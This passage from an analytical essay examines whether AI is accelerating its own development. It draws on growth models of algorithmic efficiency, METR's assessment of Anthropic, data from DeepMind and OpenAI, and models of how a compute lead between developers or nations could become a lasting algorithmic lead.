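The capability returns ranged from 0.60 to 8.22, with a median of 2.01. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. On these estimates, AI is learning to do new research tasks fast enough to sustain an acceleration, but the supply of AI labour per chip may grow too slowly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

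The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not a probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out experiment compute and training compute. It assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it, although some short research decisions, such as which large experiment to run, may be harder than a long programming job. If AI gets stuck on a few tasks like that, the METR data will make capability returns look too high.

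The finding about efficiency also rests on limited data. It depends on the compute needed to run an AI worker, but most studies measure the compute needed to train one. The main source tracks how much inference compute open-weight models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That amount falls about 3.2-fold a year, and including three estimates based on training lowers the combined figure to 2.5-fold. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%.

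Ord treats a model based only on efficiency as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. The models Ord has in mind start with AI that can already do research as well as people, so there are no tasks left that only humans can do. Tadepalli's claim that efficiency alone runs into a human bottleneck is consistent with this, because it applies to an earlier stage, when a company still needs people for some of the work.

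### The time it takes to train a successor

In the first row of the table of doubling times, the tenth doubling takes about eight days. If AI researchers benefit from a discovery only after the company trains a new model, they can't keep up that pace when training runs last weeks or months. Ord calls the time one pass around the loop takes the generation time, and shows that efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

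Growth in the r = 2 case is slower if the company upgrades its AI workforce only once every three months. Between upgrades, the old models continue the research, and the next model includes everything they have found. After 21 months, efficiency is 28 times its starting level, whereas without delays it would already have reached infinity. With the delays, efficiency passes 1,000 times its starting level between months 27 and 30, compared with 20 months without them.

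Growth in this example is still extremely fast. By month 33 the formula gives a gain of about two million, because each generation of researchers finds far more than the last. Ord emphasises that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, for example when the logarithm of efficiency grows exponentially. A fixed training time therefore prevents a singularity, but progress could still be too fast for people to keep up with.

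*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of successive development cycles. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When research is slow, most of the time goes into producing enough discoveries for a better model, but when research labour is plentiful, the length of the development cycle limits progress. The paper adds that harder research can later end the acceleration, and that companies sharing their improvements can sustain the loop together when none could alone.

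Better algorithms can shorten training, but a shorter run gives up some of the possible gain in capability. If a method becomes ten times as efficient, a company can reproduce the result of a 90-day run in nine days on the same chips. To turn the whole gain into a more capable model, it has to keep training for 90 days. It could also choose a run length in between, or give the run more chips and leave fewer for research. Testing the finished model takes time as well.

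Some discoveries can help before the next training run ends. Faster inference code lets existing models do more work on the same chips, and better scaffolding can make those models more useful without changing their parameters. A company could also continue training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. These options shorten the loop on average, but a new architecture or pretraining method still requires a new model.

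## What measurements inside the laboratories show

By late 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at leading laboratories that its effect might be visible in their data. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed search for that effect. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

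### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

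The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like the scale built by Ho and colleagues, the ECI combines many benchmarks into one capability score. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that this lower number may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. At 1.4, a year of research would produce only as much progress as about 17 months did earlier.

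The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. Recent internal models make that interpretation hard to maintain, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried a mixture of the two. This pseudonymous LessWrong commenter had an Anthropic model redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards. The new line was 1.63 times as steep as the old one. A new model can't speed up research until people have used it for a while, so dprkay also tried a version in which the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, and got 1.69.

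| Way of analysing the scores | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Before the latest internal models | 1.7 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a steeper line | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

None of these numbers is below 1, so some acceleration in benchmark scores seems likely. METR, which also draws on the redacted evidence, judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It is unsure how far this applies to less well-defined work. Models are also getting close to perfect scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes recent differences harder to measure.

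The evidence about the cause is weaker. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, when the acceleration began. Hiring may be one of them. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

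METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A larger model could still have produced a single jump in scores, because one unusually large training run need not change the rate at which runs grow. METR's conclusion also does not directly cover experiment compute.

AI systems had not yet made major contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the debate over whether a shortage of experiments will hold AI researchers back, but the details about bottlenecks are redacted.

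The other redacted parts include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is believable, since a competitor can learn what to try from a figure showing how much a method helps. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even its own staff and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen it, were uncertain how to put it together.

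Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. In the public version of an August 2026 document, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic both worked from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

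### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates this speedup in three steps.

If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithmic efficiency has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

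Researchers need experiments as well as labour to find better algorithms. If algorithmic progress scales with the square root of labour, as in the Cobb-Douglas function used here, and experiment compute grows as usual, labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times to make progress 2 to 3 times faster.

The last step accounts for discoveries getting harder. A company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, so it needs more labour every month to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. It is as if each researcher got ten days of thinking, reading and typing done in every calendar day, which is different from giving each of them nine colleagues.

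Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, close to the calculated figure. But EconoTimes reports that 12 was the top of the range in internal Slack polls, and METR gave those polls little weight because employees had not thought hard about their answers. Researchers who finish an experiment's code 12 times as fast may also still have to wait for the experiment to run.

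The match also depends on the square-root rule, which sets the labour exponent at 0.5. Anthropic's earlier statement about Mythos implied that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25. With that exponent, and with two thirds of ordinary progress coming from algorithms, a 12-fold speed-up of labour makes overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The same staff reports could therefore fit a smaller acceleration than METR measured.

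### How much of the acceleration comes from compute

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stays on its usual path while researchers speed up. Tadepalli disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published in November 2026. A laboratory whose researchers work faster has more ideas to test and gets more out of each additional chip, so it should also buy more experiment compute. With this adjustment, AI accounts for about 44% of the acceleration, down from METR's 80%, and compute accounts for about 36%.

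The Cobb-Douglas function gives exactly this split with Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI makes the researchers four times as fast, an extra chip becomes worth more than it costs, so the company buys chips until the value of the last one falls to its price. If the price of an extra chip stays the same as the company buys more, it stops when it has four times as much experiment compute. Labour and compute have then grown by the same factor, so each one's share of the gain is proportional to its exponent. Labour accounts for 55% of the 80%, or 44%, and compute accounts for the other 36%.

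The result changes if extra compute gets more expensive as the company buys more. Data centres take time to build, and a company that wants chips at short notice may have to outbid other customers. Let the marginal cost of compute, the cost of the next unit, rise in proportion to K^η, where K is the amount of experiment compute. The company stops buying when

0.45 · v · (L/K)^0.55 = c · K^η

Here L is labour, v is the value of faster progress and c is a constant. The left side is the value of a little more compute and the right side is its cost. Solving for K gives

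K ∝ L^(0.55/(0.55 + η))

and compute's share of the gain is 0.45/(1 + η). The table applies this to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, again with researchers who work four times as fast.

| Marginal cost of compute | η | Experiment compute bought | Share credited to AI labour | Share credited to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 4 times the usual | 44% | 36% |
| Rises 41% when compute doubles | 0.5 | 2.1 times | 56% | 24% |
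| Doubles when compute doubles | 1 | 1.6 times | 62% | 18% |
| Quadruples when compute doubles | 2 | 1.3 times | 68% | 12% |
| No extra compute for sale | ∞ | The usual amount | 80% | 0% |

The 44% is therefore near the low end for AI labour. It applies to a company that can buy as many chips as it wants at today's price. The formula also holds the value of faster progress constant. If that value rises for Anthropic, for example because competitors are speeding up too, the company would buy more compute than the table shows.

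Anthropic's spending allows a rough check on whether it bought what a company should buy under this argument. Its total compute spending grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. Between the average quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, it grew nearly sixfold, or a little under fivefold a year. Spending was then about a fifth above its earlier trend. If experiment compute rose above trend by the same proportion, the extra compute made algorithms improve less than 10% faster, and the lower rows of the table describe Anthropic better than the top one.

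That check can miss a lot. Spending is not the same as FLOP, and R&D took a somewhat larger share of spending in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic may also have moved chips from final training runs to experiments. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Even if METR had finished, its check might not have shown how much compute went to experiments.

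The two percentages can both be right, because they measure different things. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would lose the benefit of those chips too, and 80% is a fair estimate of AI's total effect. But only the 44% applies to AI's effect on a fixed stock of chips, as in the software feedback loop. The effects of AI and compute are also hard to separate, because AI labour itself runs on chips.

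Extra compute would also change Cotra's result. The next table assumes that two thirds of ordinary progress comes from algorithms, and that AI and any compute bought because of it account for 80% of the acceleration. It uses the square-root rule and leaves out Cotra's final adjustment for discoveries getting harder.

| Measured rate of progress | Algorithms improve faster by | Labour speed-up, compute on its usual path | Labour speed-up, compute rises equally |
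|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.4 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.9 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 2.9 | 3.3 times | 11 times | 3.3 times |

METR's data are thus consistent with researchers working either twice or ten times as fast. Cotra's estimate holds only if experiment compute has not risen much above its trend, and if either the higher measurements are right or the correction for discoveries getting harder is large.

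### A late arrival of reinforcement learning

A different explanation would give AI researchers only a small role. In response to METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) compared individual companies' records on the ordinary ECI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page that began that year and is still collecting comments. The industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up this way in 2024, but did by a similar amount in late 2025.

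Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, so the frontier did not speed up twice to four times the original trend. Anthropic overtook OpenAI because it had been improving slightly faster before its break. nostalgebraist therefore asks why large-scale reinforcement learning could not also explain Anthropic's break, with the effect arriving about a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited OpenAI's 2024 break to AI agents, because the agents of that time were not good enough to help much.

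Epoch AI's analysis supports the first half of this account. Progress had sped up on three of its four capability measures. A separate straight line for reasoning models best fitted all three, with these models jumping once in performance and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several upward-bending curves also fitted individual measures well, and a steadily growing contribution from AI would produce such a curve.

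METR gives AI most of the credit only for the current pace, and accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile, because reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI labour could have kept it going after the first gains ran out. But OpenAI's faster trend also continued in a roughly straight line after 2024, with much less help from AI, so a persistent pace is not enough to show that AI is sustaining it. METR's reasons for thinking that it is are redacted.

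METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each domain, which nostalgebraist could not see. METR was therefore in a good position to notice if the timing of larger reinforcement learning runs explained everything. But nostalgebraist's reading fits the public evidence about as well as METR's.

If a single change of method explains the faster rise in Anthropic's score, the score should keep rising in a straight line, or slow down as the gains from that method run out. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper. dprkay suspects it has already steepened, from about 1.5 times the old rate during much of 2026 to about twice the old rate recently, but the error bars are too wide to be sure.

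### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind found no such acceleration in its own data. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

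This is evidence against the simple view that a laboratory's models improve faster as soon as AI writes its code. Writing code is only part of research, and a company that codes faster but waits just as long for its experiments may not discover much more. This evidence doesn't show what happened at Anthropic, which may have had better coding models or used them differently.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, gave a different impression a month later. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

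Both statements can be true if the help from AI grew quickly in the autumn, or if AI replaced some human effort without making the total much faster. AI can also be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. A company whose discoveries are getting harder needs more labour to keep its old pace, and AI may now supply that labour. The October report should count for more until DeepMind publishes newer measurements, because it gives a measured trend, while the interview gives an executive's opinion about causes.

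### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from its own codebase. These figures complement Anthropic's benchmark scores because reinforcement learning can't explain a fall in pretraining loss, which developers measure before reinforcement learning begins.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

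The ratio is large partly because the old rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

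The scaling law gives an estimate of the effective compute behind these falls in loss, but the estimate depends on the gap between OpenAI's loss and the floor for this data, which nobody has published. If the gap was 0.5 and α is 0.15, a fall of 0.022 in a year needs only 1.35 times as much effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 needs about 12 times as much. A company gets a twelvefold increase in an ordinary year if its algorithms improve threefold and its training compute grows fourfold. On these assumptions, the unusual period was before 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining barely improved.

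In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw makes a similar case from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then finished a model code-named Spud in about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming together at once. If OpenAI had fixed its problems with large runs, it could apply all the methods it had found during those years and use chips it hadn't been able to use well before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough for another very large training run, which outsiders usually expect to take three or four months.

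gw calls this the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. It needs no acceleration in research at all. Two years of discoveries appear in the data within a few months because the company could not use them earlier. METR's candidate explanations for the faster fall also include more training compute. A large increase would make the loss fall faster even if OpenAI's algorithms were improving at their old rate, and the loss figures alone can't tell the two apart.

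The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the series may not correct for this. Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at about the time of the sudden fall in loss. A break would be expected if the fall meant that OpenAI's models were becoming more capable much faster. In a research note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason step by step. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, as happened at OpenAI before 2026. If more of the progress since then has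 come from lowering the loss and less from improving that skill, the loss can fall faster without a break in the scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve a month after METR's assessment. METR thinks the speedup is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

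OpenAI's loss doesn't clearly confirm METR's finding at Anthropic, although both show something speeding up within a few months. The break at OpenAI is in pretraining loss, with no matching break in benchmark scores, while the clearer break at Anthropic is in benchmark scores. A single cause, such as AI speeding up all research at both companies, would more likely appear in both measures at both companies.

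### Which causes each source can separate

All the explanations so far involve some mix of AI labour, experiment compute, larger training runs, new methods and ordinary hiring. Each source separates some of these factors but not others.

| Source | What it can separate | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published benchmark analysis | Faster progress from a single jump, if the internal models are included | AI labour, experiment compute, reinforcement learning and hiring |
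| METR's private evidence | Faster growth in training compute from other causes | AI's share, on which METR and Anthropic's staff remain uncertain |
| Cotra's calculation | The labour speed-up from the overall speed-up, once AI's share is given | Extra AI labour and extra experiment compute |
| Tadepalli's calculation | AI labour from compute, if the exponents and the marginal cost of compute are right | Chips bought because of AI and chips the company would have bought anyway |
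| nostalgebraist's comparison | A change across the industry from changes at single companies | Reinforcement learning and AI labour, if both arrived at Anthropic together |
| DeepMind's capability index | More AI-written code from faster progress | AI that adds nothing and AI that makes up for harder discoveries |
| OpenAI's loss series | Pretraining from reinforcement learning | Larger runs, new methods, delayed use of old ones, and AI labour |

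METR's private evidence came closest to separating them all, because it included Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress alongside its training compute, headcount and use of AI. If it also included the amount of compute used for experiments, an outsider could test Tadepalli's split directly instead of inferring it from what a company ought to buy.

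## How a compute lead could become an algorithmic lead

AI systems that do research run on chips, so a developer with more chips can run more of these systems and more experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", in a passage that Whitfill and Wu quote. But a durable advantage could be small or could keep growing.

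### A fixed lead and a growing lead

An algorithmic lead is the ratio of the leader's algorithmic efficiency to the follower's. If the ratio is 2, the leader needs half as much training compute as the follower to reach the same performance. The lead is fixed if this ratio settles at some number. It compounds if the ratio rises without limit while the leader's advantage in chips stays the same.

Even a fixed lead in algorithms multiplies a lead in chips. A developer with 3.5 times the training compute and 1.9 times the efficiency has about 6.5 times the effective compute. Once the efficiency ratio stops changing, both developers improve equally fast, and the follower could catch up by buying a known number of extra chips, whereas no fixed number would be enough if the lead compounded.

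An efficiency lead that stays fixed as a ratio becomes shorter in time if progress speeds up. A 3.5-fold lead equals about 14 months of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, but six and a half months if it improves tenfold a year.

### Two rivals in the growth law

The growth law from the section on the feedback loop shows when each kind of lead appears:

(dA/dt) / A = k · S^λ · A^(−β), with r = λ/β

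A is algorithmic efficiency, S is research input and r is the returns to research. Suppose two developers have the same k, λ and β and share no discoveries. The leader always has s times as many chips as the other developer. The results below illustrate this model and are not findings about real companies.

Before AI does any research, let each developer's research input be proportional to its chips, C. Steady growth requires S^λ · A^(−β) to stay constant, so efficiency ends up proportional to C^r. The ratio between the two developers settles at

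s^r

Once AI does all the research, input is proportional to C × A, because better algorithms let the same chips do more research. Efficiency is then proportional to (C · A)^r. Solving for A gives C^(r/(1−r)), so for r below 1 the ratio settles at

s^(r/(1−r))

If r is 1 or more, the ratio grows without limit. The table uses s = 3.5.

| r | Settled ratio without AI researchers | Settled ratio with AI researchers |
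|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 150 |
| 0.85 | 2.9 | 1,200 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 79,000 |
| 1 | 3.5 | No limit |

The jump comes from repeated rounds of feedback. The leader's extra chips first give it an efficiency lead of s^r. That lead makes its AI workforce more productive, which multiplies the lead by s^(r²), and the next round multiplies it by s^(r³). The exponents add up to r + r² + r³ + ..., which equals r/(1−r) when r is below 1. The sum is 1 at r = 0.5 and 4 at r = 0.8, because later rounds shrink more slowly when r is higher. At r = 1 every round adds as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

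When r is near 1, small errors in it therefore greatly change the settled lead. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.85 makes that lead eight times as large. Tadepalli's range for r, 0.45 to 2.52, allows anything from a settled lead of 2.8 to one that grows forever. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, says the fundamental question is whether full self-improvement gives the frontrunner a decisive lead or takes effect gradually. In this model the answer depends on r, which nobody has measured precisely enough to settle the question.

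Large leads also build up slowly. In the next table, both developers start at the same efficiency, with AI researchers and fixed hardware. The follower's first doubling takes six months, and λ is 0.5.

| r | Ratio after 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 16 | 150 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 11 | 420 | No limit |

After six months the three cases look almost the same, so an observer could not tell from early data whether a lead was going to compound. At r = 0.8, the 150-fold lead would take so long to reach that something else would probably change first.

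If experiments matter as much as labour and the number of experiments depends only on chips, the threshold for r rises to 2, as it does for a single developer. The settled ratio becomes s^(r/(1−r/2)), which is 2.3 at r = 0.5 and only 5.3 at r = 0.8. So how easily labour can replace experiments may matter more than the exact value of r.

A lead can also grow for a while and then shrink. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI helps to improve only one part of the training process. Suppose training has two parts whose compute requirements add up, so that 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. AI can improve only the second. Let A₁ be 10 for both developers. If the leader's A₂ is 100 and the follower's is 10, the leader is 1.8 times as efficient overall. When both improve A₂ another tenfold,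 the leader's advantage falls to 1.09 times, because the part that AI can't improve now limits them both.

### Forethought's estimate of the American advantage

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The gap between individual companies is smaller, with a leading American laboratory having roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this may make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The national figure is uncertain. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven in *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency two weeks later.

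The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so Parrack's estimate roughly follows a square-root law. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models an agreement to pause AI development, assumes the same law. Neither the estimate nor the assumption is a measurement of how much faster research goes with more chips.

Research speed grows more slowly than compute because a laboratory tests its most promising ideas first. Suppose the follower runs 100 experiments and makes 10 useful discoveries. If discoveries grow with the square root of the number of experiments, a leader that runs 350 makes about 19. Its first 100 experiments yield one discovery per 10, but the next 250 yield one per 28 or so. Some of the extra experiments also duplicate one another, and others have to wait for earlier results.

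Parrack's 1.9 is the ratio of research speeds at equal capability, which is s^λ in the growth law. It happens to equal the settled efficiency ratio for r = 0.5 without AI researchers. If r is below 1, the leader uses up its easier ideas sooner, and its speed advantage disappears as the efficiency ratio settles. Faster research today is therefore compatible with either a lead that settles or one that keeps growing.

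Parrack concludes that the United States could probably slow its AI development without falling behind. Under the square-root law, the American laboratory could match its counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute for research as its counterpart, it would be about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest of its compute for safety, security or serving customers.

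Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States doesn't. If the United States has nine times China's compute, an American company with more than a ninth of the American total would still have more than a single project that used every Chinese chip. A company with a quarter of the total would have 2.25 times the Chinese project's compute and do research 1.5 times as fast. Four equal Chinese laboratories that merged would work only about twice as fast as each did alone, and they would gain even less if they already shared their discoveries.

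Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed while the United States was slowing down, or if it lost its lead by accident. Failed controls would reduce s. After an accidental loss, the United States would still have more chips, so it could recover more easily, unless China got far enough ahead for AI researchers to make up for its smaller supply of chips. Under the growth law, China getting that far ahead is a serious danger only if r is near or above 1, which is also when a compute lead would otherwise be most valuable.

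### Adding spillover

So far the two developers have learned nothing from each other. In reality methods spread, and a follower that is further behind has more to learn. Let G be the natural logarithm of the efficiency ratio, and let spillover close the gap at a rate δ. Then

dG/dt = g_L − g_F − δ · G

where g_L and g_F are the rates at which the leader and the follower improve through their own research. The lead stops growing when

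G = (g_L − g_F) / δ

At that point, the follower gains as much each year by learning from the leader as the leader adds to its lead through faster research, so the lead stays constant. Without learning from the leader, the follower would keep falling further behind.

In the table, the leader's efficiency improves tenfold a year, and its research is 1.87 times as fast as the follower's when the two are equally efficient. Sustaining that pace requires both developers to increase their chips about 1.8-fold a year if r = 0.8, while their hardware is fixed if r = 1. The first column gives the share of the logarithmic gap that spillover would close in a year if both developers stopped their own research.

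| Share of the gap closed in a year | Settled ratio, r = 0.8 | Settled ratio, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | No limit |
| 22% | 12 | 73 |
| 39% | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| 63% | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Even slow spillover cuts the lead from 150-fold to 12-fold. At r = 1, it also keeps the lead constant when it would otherwise grow. A rough estimate of how fast methods spread could therefore be more useful than a better estimate of r.

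If r is above 1, spillover at a constant rate can't stop the lead from growing, because g_L − g_F keeps rising as both developers accelerate. If both improve twice as fast through their own research and δ stays the same, the settled ratio is squared, rising from 2.9 to 8.5. But AI researchers could also speed up copying by reading everything a competitor publishes and reconstructing its methods. If δ doubled too, the lead would stay at 2.9.

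Gan applies a similar term to capability instead of efficiency. A follower six months behind closes about 11% of the gap each month by learning from the leader, and this learning accounts for 81% of its early progress. These numbers come from fitting the model to an invented scenario, not from data on real companies. In the model, a follower can get most of its early progress from spillover and still catch up slowly. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows. With as many chips as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

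Spillover also can't put the follower ahead, since its contribution falls to zero when the two are level. Copying takes time too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would have to train a model, which might take three months. In that time, a leader that improves tenfold a year would become 1.8 times as efficient.

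Copying could still save a follower a lot of compute. Epoch AI notes that a competitor that learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. Final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a competitor that had to pay only for those runs could in principle keep close to a leader with ten times its budget. That is an extreme case, because real followers learn only part of what the leader knows and have to check much of it themselves.

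Leaders also copy ideas from others. Epoch AI expects spillover to fall well short of offsetting a tenfold compute gap, partly because large companies read the academic literature, hire researchers from smaller rivals and can use the methods behind open models. The term δ · G includes only what flows to the follower, so it overstates how much the exchange narrows the lead.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models improvements that can spread between laboratories in every direction. It measures how strongly an improvement at one laboratory feeds later progress there (internal strength) and elsewhere (exchange strength), on a scale where 1 just offsets the growing difficulty of research. If two identical laboratories have an internal strength of 0.7 and an exchange strength of 0.4, their joint progress is self-amplifying because the sum, 1.1, is more than 1, but any gap between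 them shrinks because the difference, 0.3, is less than 1. If two secretive laboratories have an internal strength of 1.2 and an exchange strength of 0.1, the difference is 1.1, so any gap grows. In this model, free exchange can speed up AI progress while preventing any one developer from pulling away.

### Other breaks in the chain

Chips help a developer find algorithms only if it uses them for research. Dean and Larsen describe a hypothetical laboratory that devotes 64% of its compute to research on capabilities and 19% to customers, and a second version in which research on capabilities gets 19% and customers get 51%. If a leader with 3.5 times as many chips as its follower chose the second split and the follower chose the first, the leader would have only 1.04 times as much research compute. Under the square-root law, its research would be 2% faster than the follower's.

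But customers bring in money for more chips, so this choice can reduce the lead now and increase s later. *Decisive Economic Advantage* models a leader and a follower that compete in AI capabilities, deployment across the economy and computing infrastructure. It argues that even with equally good models, the economic feedback could still widen the gap between them. The lead in chips can therefore keep growing even as the lead in algorithms disappears.

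Poor research management can also waste a compute lead. If a leader with 3.5 times its rival's chips made half as much progress from the same research input, its research would be only 0.94 times as fast as the rival's. Epoch AI thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for the amount of compute used. It also suggests that a shortage of chips can push a company towards risky ideas that would save a lot of compute, while a company with huge training runs may stick to proven methods because a failed run is so expensive.

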